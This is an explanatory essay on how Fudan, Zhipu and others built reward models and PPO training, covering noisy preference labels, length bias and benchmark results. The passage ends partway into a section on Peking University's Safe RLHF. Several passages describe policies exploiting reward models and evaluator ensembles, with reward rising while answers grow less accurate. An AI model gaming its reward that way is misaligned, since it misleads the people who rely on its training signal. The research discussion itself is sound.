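Fudan's second study found that reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data gave the higher score to the answer labeled worse in about a quarter of the pairs. Correcting or softening the suspicious labels made PPO more stable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* appeared in January 2024, six months after the PPO study, and addresses two problems. The first is that some preference pairs have the worse answer marked as better, or have no clearly better answer. The second is that a reward model gets worse at telling answers apart once PPO has moved the policy's answers away from the reward model's training data.

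The team later published its work on the first problem separately, with a co-author from Baichuan. That paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), defines the kinds of pair more clearly and describes a way to turn the models' votes directly into training labels.

### Ten reward models vote on each pair

A label records which answer the annotator preferred but not how strongly. To estimate the strength, the team trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, each time in a different random order. For pair $i$, model $m$ gives the chosen answer a score and the rejected answer another, and the difference is

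$$d_{i,m} = r_m(x_i, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_m(x_i, y_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_{i,m}$$

The average, $\hat\mu_i$, is the pair's preference strength. It is large and positive when the models, on average, score the annotator's chosen answer well above the rejected one, near zero when they score the two about equally, and negative when they score the rejected answer higher. The standard deviation of the ten differences measures how much the score gap varies from model to model.

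Wang and colleagues give an example of each kind.

| User's request | Answer the annotator chose | Answer the annotator rejected | Mean strength | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A singer's home address | Refuses, calling it illegal and unethical | Offers an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
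| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | Gives a paragraph of sensible advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |

The usual formula converts the models' score difference of −5.86 into a 0.3% probability that the annotator chose the better answer. The label on the third pair is almost certainly a mistake.

About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative average, and many were close to zero. For the negative pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had all been trained on those pairs to favour the annotator's choice. Training on the same pairs also means the method can miss errors. If the models memorise a wrong label, the pair gets a positive average and looks correctly labelled.

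To check the votes, the team had GPT-4 label the HH-RLHF validation pairs, sorted them by preference strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group closest to zero (little better than chance) and 16.4% in the lowest group.

So the votes predict whether GPT-4 will agree with a label. But even in the lowest group, GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on about one pair in six. If GPT-4 was right about those pairs, reversing every label in the group would make them wrong.

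### Training on the good and bad pairs separately

The team next divided the training set into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model from scratch on each tenth.

| Pairs, from weakest to strongest | Preference strength | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% ("incorrect") | Below 0 | Worse than chance |
| Next 20% ("ambiguous") | Around 0 | About 50% |
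| Highest 60% ("correct") | Positive | Better than chance |

By this measure, a reward model learned nothing useful, or the opposite of what it should, from two-fifths of the data. The strongest tenth did not give the best results, as training loss fell quickly while validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. A model may get pairs like the one about the singer's address right just by spotting a few words of refusal, which would not help it choose between two reasonable answers.

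The result for the lowest 20% is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks. The team chose those pairs because ten models trained on the whole dataset disagreed with their labels. A new model trained only on such pairs will tend to learn the opposite of what the ten learned, and so do badly on validation data that resembles the rest of the dataset. This would happen whether the labels were wrong or expressed a consistent minority view. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, because GPT-4 did not learn its preferences from these labels.

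### How the team changed the labels

Three of the remedies change how much the reward model trusts each label. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, and let $q$ be the weight that training puts on that choice. The loss becomes

$$L = -\big[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Ordinary training sets $q$ to 1, so a bigger gap between the two scores always lowers the loss. The other settings work as follows.

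- Label flipping sets $q$ to 0 for pairs that the votes mark as incorrect, which reverses the label.
- Label smoothing sets $q$ somewhere between 0 and 1, so that the model stops short of complete confidence.
- Soft labels, the method in the later paper, set $q$ separately for each pair to $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, the probability implied by the vote.

For any $q$, the loss is lowest when the score gap is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The next table applies this to the three example pairs, with an illustrative $q$ of 0.9 for smoothing.

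| Method | Singer's address | Running routine | Studying for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | As large as possible | As large as possible | As large as possible |
| Label flipping | As large as possible | As large as possible | As large as possible, in favour of the rejected answer |
| Label smoothing | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Soft labels | 9.16 | 0.0027 | −5.86 |

Smoothing every pair's label equally limits the harm from wrong labels but also weakens correct ones. Soft labels avoid this, but they train the new reward model to imitate the average of the ten old ones, including its errors.

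An adaptive margin is the team's other way to use the votes. It borrows an idea from Meta's Llama 2, whose developers required a larger score gap when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. Fudan had no such ratings for HH-RLHF, so it used the vote:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - \hat\mu\big)$$

If a new model scores both answers equally, its loss is 9.16 on the pair about the singer's address and 0.003 on the pair about studying. The first pair therefore has a large effect on training and the second has almost none. The formula Wang and colleagues print subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so they presumably used the version above. They also combine the two ideas by flipping the incorrect labels first and then applying the margins. Flipping or smoothing reduced the harm from the lowest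 20% and improved performance.

### Keeping the reward model useful as the policy changes

Better labels do not solve the second problem, because the policy soon produces answers unlike any in the preference data. The January study tests two techniques to address this problem.

Contrastive learning trains the reward model's internal representations of answers to be more distinct. In one version, the model processes the same text twice while randomly switching off different parts of the network. This gives two slightly different representations, $h_i$ and $h_i'$, and an extra loss brings them together while moving them away from those of other texts in the batch:

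$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_j')/\tau)}$$

Here "sim" measures how similar two representations are, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The team tried the loss on the representations of single answers and on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The loss uses no preference labels, so it can help the model distinguish two answers but not learn which is better.

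The meta-learning technique, which the researchers later described separately in *MetaRM* (2024), uses answers from the current policy without asking anyone to label them. It goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them. The system computes a quantity $J$, which is larger when the scores for one prompt differ more, and makes a temporary change to the reward model's parameters that increases $J$.
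3. The temporarily changed model scores a batch of the original preference pairs, and the system works out how to reduce its ordinary loss on them.
4. The system applies that correction to the original parameters and discards the temporary ones.

With $\theta$ for the parameters, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ for the step sizes, and $L$ for the ordinary loss, this is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

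The procedure favours parameters that stay accurate on the labelled pairs after being changed to spread out the scores of new answers. After one round of PPO, the team can update the reward model this way and start another round. This costs much less than Anthropic's online training, which needed new human comparisons, but it gives less information. If the policy starts producing a new kind of false but confident answer, meta-learning may separate its score from the others without ranking it below better answers.

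### Results in PPO

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train policies against the denoised reward models and compared them with a policy trained against an ordinary one. GPT-4 judged the policies from the denoised models clearly better on harmful requests. Their advantage on ordinary requests was smaller, much as in the first study. The team suggested that the harmlessness labels had more noise to remove, and that learning to be helpful and harmless at once might also create a conflict. They also report that adjusting the labels made reinforcement learning more stable.

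The team compared the meta-learning policy with the SFT model, using both GPT-4 and human annotators as judges. On dialogue, the policy's win rate rose over the first three rounds and fell in the fourth. The team concluded that the method has an upper limit, which makes sense because every round relies on the same original labels to decide which answers are good.

GPT-4 both checked the preference votes and judged the policies. If GPT-4 and the voting models both favor long answers, the votes will look accurate and the policies trained on them will look good. The human comparisons provide some protection, because annotators usually agreed with GPT-4, but the annotators might also favor long answers.

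### Can voting reveal a wrong label?

Voting reduces only the errors that differ between models. Suppose each model's estimate of a pair's strength is the true strength plus an error shared by all ten models and an error of its own. Averaging the ten estimates reduces the individual errors by a factor of about three if they are independent, but leaves the shared error unchanged. The standard deviation doesn't reveal the shared error either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a general mathematical argument that disagreement among judges provides information only about their individual errors, not about an error they all share.

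Fudan's voters probably share a good deal, because they trained on the same pairs and differed only in the order in which they saw them. Length is an obvious candidate. In the example about studying, a vote for the longer answer would have been right, but Fudan's first study had found a reward model that also favoured longer answers when they contained invented facts. (Zhipu balanced the lengths of answers when training its own reward model.)

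More varied voting models might have helped. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared groups of reward models that differed from pre-training onwards with groups that differed only in fine-tuning. The first kind generalised better, though both beat single models. Policies still exploited the groups because the models in each group all made similar mistakes. These experiments used the groups to score a policy's answers rather than to clean data, but shared mistakes weaken both uses.

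A low vote can also mark a correct label on a difficult pair. For instance, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that can't follow a proof may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a terse correct one, and flipping the label would then train the model to make the same mistake. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) partly supports this concern. It found that examples with a high validation loss made alignment worse, but that in a comparison of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones benefited from a higher proportion of difficult examples. If those labels had been wrong, larger models should not have gained from them.

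Some pairs may also have no right label. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement among annotators to their different perspectives, and recommends that reward models give such answers similar scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the concern that some annotators choose an answer without having any preference. The pair about the running routine could easily have no right label. Soft labels are a sensible way to handle such a pair, since they train the new model to score the two replies about equally. Flipping is much riskier, because it replaces a doubtful label with a confident one in the opposite direction.

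Adding more voters of the same kind can't show whether labels conflict because some are wrong or because people disagree. Suppose 60% of the labels on pairs of a certain type favour the more cautious answer. The labels would look the same whether everyone preferred caution and 40% of the labels were mistakes, or people really were split 60 to 40. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that one generally can't work out the error rate for each case from noisy labels alone, and they use a small set of trusted labels to calibrate it. The Fudan team could have used its GPT-4 labels this way, but it used them to check the votes rather than to correct the votes.

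### Later work on noisy preferences

Estimates of how much of HH-RLHF is mislabelled depend heavily on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic tool called Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF samples as possibly mislabelled, compared with 48% for a dataset of Reddit comments and under 4% for HelpSteer, another dataset with human labels. The HH-RLHF figure is not directly comparable with Fudan's 25%. It covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of pairs, which suggests that the tool assessed each answer separately. It could then have flagged a good answer that lost to a better one, even though the annotator had chosen correctly.

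*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), by a newer group from Fudan's natural language processing laboratory, cites the January 2024 study's estimate that 20–30% of HH-RLHF is noisy. The group warns that a reward model that selects its own training pairs tends to keep the ones that agree with its existing errors. They instead train two reward models together. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. The system also orders the pairs from easy to hard to keep the two models at a similar level.

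They trained 3-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs that does not come from HH-RLHF.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 66.5% |
| Two independent models, scores combined | 68.8% |
| One model selecting its own pairs | 71.2% |
| One model with pairs ordered from easy to hard, no filtering | 73.7% |
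| Two models selecting pairs for each other, with the same ordering | 76.4% and 77.6% |

Simply combining two models gained little, which suggests that their errors overlap. About two-thirds of the method's gain over the ordinary model comes from ordering the pairs without discarding any, so removing bad labels contributes less than the method's description implies. The main comparisons cover three other methods for training on noisy labels, but not Fudan's flipping and soft labels, so the results don't show which approach is better.

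Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on different halves of the data and used PPO to train a policy against each. On harmlessness prompts, the policy based on the most reliable pairs won 64% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 40% for the policy based on the full dataset. This is good evidence that selection can matter more than quantity. The half with high losses and low accuracy still produced a policy that won 34% and lost 20%, so many of those labels must have been useful. That half is much larger than Fudan's lowest fifth and will contain more good labels, but the result is another reason to be cautious about flipping labels.

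Many tests of such methods use artificial noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, reverses the labels on randomly selected pairs, and Zhang and colleagues do the same in some of their experiments. Random reversals let researchers know which labels are wrong, but they affect easy and difficult pairs equally, and a reversed label on an easy pair is simple to detect. Fudan studied the errors already in the data, which is harder to score but closer to the real problem. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to bridge the two approaches by modelling the chance of a reversed label as dependent on the pair's content.

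Other researchers have looked for better information than votes. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets margins using data on which of two preferences is stronger. *DORM* (2025) starts with something close to Fudan's idea, giving each pair an initial weight based on the models' uncertainty and disagreement. It then adjusts the weights to improve performance on validation data, which can correct for a mistaken vote. A 12-billion-parameter reward model trained this way on 50,000 samples reached 90.5% on RewardBench.

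Using several evaluators has not stopped policies from exploiting them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems with a group of language models as evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's answers became less accurate.

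## How did Zhipu build RLHF for ChatGLM?

Zhipu collected 221,866 human comparisons of chatbot answers, trained a reward model on them, and used PPO to train ChatGLM against it. Zhipu's main change to PPO was to reward an answer for scoring higher than a reference answer to the same prompt. *ChatGLM-RLHF*, which Zhipu and its partners at Tsinghua University released in April 2024, describes this work. When the first ChatGLM models came out in March 2023, their makers said they had used RLHF but did not explain how.

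### What the makers disclosed in 2023

The first ChatGLM came as a 130-billion-parameter model that ran as an online service and a smaller one, ChatGLM-6B, that anyone could download. THUDM, the Tsinghua group that shared the smaller model on Hugging Face, wrote in the README that it had followed pre-training with SFT, "feedback bootstrap" and RLHF. The README does not define "feedback bootstrap" or give any details about the RLHF.

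The developers repeated the claim in talks. Dong (2023), in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, labels both sizes "SFT + RLHF" but an intermediate model, InstructGLM, only "SFT", so the developers seem to have meant a separate stage of training. Tang's roadmap in *ChatGLM*, modelled on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, ends with reinforcement learning from users' feedback on dialogue. But Zhang (2023), in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, says testing of the chat service began on 14 March 2023, and Dong gives the same date for the release of ChatGLM-6B. It isn't clear which users could have supplied the feedback before then.

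Zhipu's description of its training became vaguer with the second generation in June. Cyzone's *ChatGLM2-6B*, a copy of that model's README, mentions "human preference alignment training", which could mean PPO, a simpler method or even fine-tuning on answers that people liked. The README reports large gains on tests of knowledge and mathematics, including 33% on C-Eval, but these are weak evidence about alignment, and the developers had also replaced the base model.

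Sun and colleagues therefore had good reason to list ChatGLM's alignment method as unknown in their MOSS paper, though they listed PPO for Alibaba's Qwen. Outsiders still can't establish who compared the first ChatGLM's answers, how many comparisons they made, which algorithm the developers used, or how much the training improved the model.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* doesn't settle these points, because its experiments used later models. These were the third-generation ChatGLM3-6B and a 32-billion-parameter model with the version number 2310, presumably for October 2023. In 2023 conference slides, Tsinghua University presented ChatGLM as a step "toward unclosing the secret" behind GPT. The published weights let other people run and modify ChatGLM-6B, but they don't show what preference data shaped it.

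### Choosing prompts and comparing answers

The pipeline in the 2024 paper started with selecting prompts. The team drew up a taxonomy of what users might want and made sure every category had enough prompts. A classifier then checked whether each prompt had a clear intention, made sense, and was something a model could answer. A request for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of 5,000 passed. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" failed because it had no clear meaning, and a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number failed because no model could answer it.

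Removing unanswerable prompts saves annotators' time, but it also removes a good opportunity to teach honesty. The best reply to the lottery question is that nobody knows the number. Without such prompts, the reward model is trained on few pairs in which an admission of ignorance beats an invented answer. Fudan's English reward model had made the mistake of preferring an invented answer.

Annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one overall, considering helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness included meeting every requirement in the prompt, giving accurate information, reasoning consistently and writing fluently. Answers that unexpectedly mixed Chinese and English lost credit for fluency. The team discarded ties and cyclic preferences, in which annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't match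 all three of those preferences.

The resulting dataset had 221,866 comparisons, more than five times Fudan's 39,000 Chinese pairs. The conversations averaged 2.4 turns, and the answers averaged 268 tokens. The paper does not report how often annotators agreed, so the amount of noise in the labels is unknown.

The paper is also inconsistent about where the answers came from. According to the introduction, ChatGLM's SFT model wrote both answers in each pair, but according to the data section, the team used "various chat models" to make the answers diverse. This matters because pairs from unequal models can be too easy, as they were in MOSS's preference data.

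### Keeping length out of the reward

Fudan's reward model had favoured long answers. To prevent this in its own model, Zhipu sorted its preference pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer was preferred in half the pairs.

Suppose a bucket holds 1,000 pairs whose answers differ in length by 100 to 150 tokens, and annotators chose the longer answer in 700 of them. Keeping all 300 pairs in which the shorter answer won, and 300 of the others, would balance the bucket. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would then be right only half the time. The paper doesn't specify whether the team dropped pairs, as in this example, or repeated some. If the team balanced only the dataset as a whole, a reward model could still use length to predict the preferred answer, since longer answers might win most pairs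 with a large length difference and lose most pairs with a small one.

Narrower buckets remove more of the bias, according to the paper, but each holds fewer pairs to balance. Balancing treats a longer answer chosen for its length the same as one chosen because it covered more of the question, so it may also weaken a legitimate preference for thorough answers.

The team also found that the reward model's scores fluctuated a lot during training. The usual pairwise loss lets both scores in a pair drift up or down together, so Zhipu added a second term:

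$$L_{\text{REG}} = r(x,y_w)^2 + r(x,y_l)^2$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 have the same pairwise loss as 0.5 and −0.5, but the new term is about 20,400 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The term therefore keeps scores close to zero during training, whereas OpenAI shifted its scores only after training. It also shrinks the gap between the two scores, so giving it too much weight would weaken the reward model's preferences. The paper doesn't report the weight.

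### Why absolute scores mislead

Even after these corrections, typical scores varied widely between tasks such as creative writing, mathematics and role-play. A high score could mean that an answer was good, or only that the reward model tended to give high scores for that kind of task.

Suppose the policy answers two prompts, one asking for a birthday poem and the other for the solution to a maths problem.

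| | Birthday poem | Maths problem |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the policy's new answer | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Score of the reference answer | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Difference | −0.5 | 1.2 |

The poem is worse than the reference poem, and the maths answer is better than the reference solution. But early in training, a critic that can't yet tell the two tasks apart might predict the average score, 1.85, for both. The poem then gets an advantage of 1.65 and the maths answer −1.65, so PPO makes the weak poem more probable and the improved solution less probable. Normalising rewards with one running mean and standard deviation, as Fudan advised, would not fix this, since the poem would still score above the maths answer.

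Zhipu had a reference answer to each prompt generated and scored before PPO began, then subtracted its score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer and the last term is the usual KL penalty. With the numbers above, the average difference is 0.35, so the same uninformed critic would give the poem a negative advantage and the maths answer a positive one.

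Subtracting the reference answer's reward means the critic doesn't have to learn how high the reward model's scores tend to be for each kind of prompt. It doesn't change which answer to a prompt is best, because $r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ is the same whatever the policy writes, and a perfect critic would produce the same advantages without it. The subtraction should help most at the start, when the policy's answers are much like the reference answers and the average reward is close to zero. But a single reference answer may be unusually good or bad, so some differences between prompts will remain.

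The team found training stable enough with this change that it normalised neither rewards nor advantages. It also ran PPO on the 32-billion-parameter model with and without the reference score, under the same settings. The reward improved similarly in both runs, but with the reference score it started near zero and, according to the paper, training was steadier.

The paper reports that the KL divergence in this test grew much less *without* the reference score, "as expected", meaning that the policy drifted less from the SFT model. If this is correct as printed, Zhipu's method gave a steadier start but more drift for a similar gain in reward, a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. However, "as expected" suggests that the team meant the opposite and reversed the labels.

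Zhipu also screened the prompts before PPO. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team removed any prompt whose scores had a variance below a threshold. PPO has little to learn from answers that all earn about the same reward. But the reward model may give similar scores to a correct solution and an incorrect one, and the filter would then discard a maths problem that the policy still gets wrong half the time.

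### Protecting abilities that the reward model overlooks

After SFT, the model answered "who are you?" by calling itself ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid JSON, a structured text format that other software reads. The paper calls this capability forgetting and attributes it to differences between the SFT and RLHF data, and possibly to a reward model that can't assess such fine details. "An AI assistant" is a reasonable answer, and a missing bracket hardly affects how a response reads, though it can stop a program from reading it.

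The KL penalty does little to prevent errors this small. Suppose the reference model gives the words "an AI assistant" a probability of 0.01 at that point, and the policy gives them 0.9. The log-ratio is about 4.5, so with OpenAI's coefficient of 0.02 the policy loses only 0.09 points of reward. If the RLHF prompts include no questions about the model's identity, the policy loses no reward for this error.

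Zhipu therefore added a supervised loss to every PPO step. Along with the policy's own answers, each step included a small number of human-annotated examples for particular tasks, and the model trained to predict those answers word by word:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in D_S} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss, $D_S$ is the set of examples, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. (The paper writes $\beta$ here, the same symbol as for the KL penalty.)

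InstructGPT's added term has the same form but uses ordinary pre-training text, which helps protect broad abilities. But training on web pages written before ChatGLM existed can't preserve a model's knowledge that its name is ChatGLM, and those pages contain few examples of a user's request followed by exactly the right JSON. Zhipu's examples can cover both. However, someone has to notice that an ability is deteriorating, or guess that it will, and supply examples of it. This is more practical for Zhipu than for a university lab, because a company that runs a public service hears about such failures from its users.

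The paper offers a plausible fix but doesn't report how often the model misidentified itself or produced invalid JSON before and after the fix. It also doesn't compare the supervised examples with pre-training text.

### Running PPO on 32 billion parameters

*ChatGLM-RLHF* cites Fudan's PPO study as an example of earlier work on small models. PPO on ChatGLM's 32-billion-parameter version ran for two to three days on 8 or 16 servers, each with eight A100 processors. A single server has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to train a policy and a critic of this size because they need about 1,024 gigabytes.

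Speed was the harder problem. Engineers usually combine three methods to spread a large model over many processors. Data parallelism runs copies of the model on different examples. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's calculations between processors. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different processors, each passing its output to the next.

Pipeline parallelism works well in SFT because the whole answer is known in advance, so many examples can move through the stages one after another. When the model generates an answer, it can't start on the next token until the last stage has finished the current one. With four stages and one batch of answers, three stages are idle at any moment. Generation took more than 80% of PPO's training time, so Zhipu dropped pipeline parallelism for PPO and used only the other two methods.

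### A simpler alternative

Zhipu also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford had published in 2023. DPO avoids generating answers during training, and it needs no critic. It relies on a mathematical property of the KL-penalised reward. For the best possible policy, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a number that depends only on the prompt. That number cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, so the log-ratios can replace the scores in the reward model's loss:

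$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Starting from the reference model, training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Because the answers already exist, DPO can use the same three kinds of parallelism as SFT.

The original DPO method learns directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. Zhipu kept its reward model and used it to build training pairs from answers with different scores. The team could then make new pairs without new annotation, but the reward model's mistakes carried over into DPO training, as they had with PPO.

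### Scores on AlignBench

The team tested its models on AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese questions with reference answers. GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10. THUDM, which publishes the benchmark, has ties to the team that built the models. The table shows overall scores, scores for selected categories and average answer length.

| | 6B SFT | 6B DPO | 6B PPO | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
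| Overall | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |
| Open questions | 6.55 | 7.29 | 6.84 | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
| Writing | 6.72 | 6.85 | 7.13 | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Role-play | 6.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| Logic | 4.02 | 3.81 | 3.90 | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |
| Maths | 2.71 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Professional knowledge | 4.80 | 5.64 | 5.93 | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Length in tokens | 255.3 | 427.5 | 237.4 | 305.6 | 410.9 | 379.6 |

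PPO raised the overall score by 0.32 points at 6 billion parameters and 0.38 at 32 billion. These gains are useful but much smaller than the 1.79-point gap between the two SFT models. The larger SFT model outscored gpt-3.5-turbo (6.08) before any RLHF. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 7.53.

The paper concludes that the reward model suits creative tasks better than advanced reasoning, but its results are mixed. On the larger model, PPO improved logic by 0.60 points, slightly more than role-play and clearly more than writing. On the smaller model, it improved maths by 0.86 points and made role-play worse. The larger model gained more than a point only on open questions.

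PPO beat DPO by only 0.10 points overall on the smaller model and 0.07 on the larger. If the PPO and DPO versions' scores on a typical question differed by about 2 points, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.07 over 683 questions. On the larger model, DPO did better in four of the eight categories and PPO in three, with a tie in professional knowledge. The team's summary that PPO had a slight edge but took far more resources to run is fair enough.

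The answer lengths are better evidence for PPO, but the paper misreports them. For the larger model, it gives increases over the SFT model of 32.6% with DPO and 22.9% with PPO, but its own averages give 34.5% and 24.2%. Both reported percentages would be about right if the SFT model's answers averaged 309 or 310 tokens, so they may come from an earlier measurement.

Compared with its SFT version, the smaller model wrote answers that were 7% shorter after PPO and 67% longer after DPO, although the paper also says that every trained model's answers got longer. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, as the paper acknowledges, so length may explain some of the larger model's improvement, but it can't explain the smaller PPO model's. That model scored higher than its DPO counterpart with answers little more than half as long, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that PPO improved something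 other than length.

### What "15% more wins" means

Human evaluators compared the larger PPO model with its SFT version on 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight categories. The PPO model won 30% of the comparisons, lost 15% and tied 55%. The "15% more wins" in the abstract is the difference between the win and loss rates, in percentage points.

Ties were common because the team had set a lenient rule for them, so that a win would mark a clear advantage. That rule also makes the result hard to compare with Fudan's or OpenAI's. If ties count as half a win, ChatGLM's PPO model won 57.5% of the time, almost the same as Fudan's English model on ordinary requests. If ties are excluded, it won two-thirds of the time, compared with 59% for Fudan's.

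Over 400 prompts, a lead of 30% to 15% is far too large to be due to chance. The results for individual categories are less certain. PPO won 20 of the 50 creative-writing prompts and lost 4, but in maths it won 8 and lost 7. Programming improved more than the team expected, with 11 wins and 3 losses, even though the reward model had trouble spotting errors in code. According to the paper, the programming prompts mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up software on Linux, so the result doesn't show that PPO made the model better at writing programs.

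Two people judged every prompt, but the paper doesn't explain how the team combined their verdicts. If disagreements counted as ties, they would account for some of the 55%. The evaluators also didn't compare PPO with DPO, because the team had already chosen PPO based on GPT-4's scores. Neither this test nor AlignBench has a category for harmful requests. Annotators had considered safety in their comparisons, and Fudan's largest gains had been on harmful requests, but Zhipu didn't publish any measurement of whether RLHF made ChatGLM safer.

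### A reward model that was right 65% of the time

On a test set of carefully checked human comparisons, the larger reward model picked the preferred answer 65% of the time and the smaller one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Meta had reported about 64% for its largest Llama 2 reward model, though on different data. The larger ChatGLM reward model reached only 68% on its training data, so it had not simply memorised the annotators' choices. Noisy labels could explain the low training accuracy, and so could the length balancing, which made length less useful for predicting the preferred answer.

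A reward model this inaccurate can still be useful. PPO learns from many thousands of answers, so if the reward model overrates some and underrates others at random, the errors mostly cancel out. Consistent errors don't, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which kind the model makes. The human evaluation is better evidence that the reward model was good enough for PPO to improve ChatGLM.

Increasing the reward model from 6 to 32 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 9 percentage points above chance to 15. The team considered this gain small and took it as a sign that scale has limited benefits. But the gain was not that small, and two model sizes are too few to establish a limit.

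## How did Baichuan and Alibaba's Qwen team build theirs?

Both teams trained a reward model on their own annotators' comparisons of answers and then ran PPO against it, much as OpenAI had. They published their methods in September 2023, seven months before Zhipu. Each team's long report describes a whole family of models and covers RLHF in only a page or two, so it omits many details. Both reports still list enough PPO settings to compare with Fudan's.

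Baichuan's first open model, released in June 2023, was a base model, trained to continue text rather than to answer users, so it had no RLHF. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents its successors, two base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a chat version of each. Seven of the paper's 55 authors came from Peking University, and six of them also worked on the university's Beaver project, which had its own approach to RLHF.

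### Peking University's separate scores for help and harm

The Beaver group asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. When annotators instead choose the better of two answers overall, they have to decide for themselves how much harm outweighs how much help. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, which came out in July 2023. The group took provocative questions, many from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and had Alpaca-7B write several answers to each. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

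More than 70 annotators then checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Next, they ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has about 334,000 safety labels, covering 99,734 different answers, and 361,903 comparisons of each kind. Annotators agreed on 82% of the safety labels but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones.

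In October 2023, a month after Baichuan 2, the group published a training method that uses both kinds of label. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train an ordinary reward model, $r$, on the helpfulness comparisons and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness data. The cost model gives each answer a score, $c$, that is higher for more harmful answers. Its loss for a pair is

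$$L = -\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_s)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\, c(x,y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_s\, c(x,y_s)\big)$$

where $y_h$ is the more harmful answer and $y_s$ the safer one. The signs $s_h$ and $s_s$ are +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one that they labelled safe. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. An ordinary reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but here zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful.

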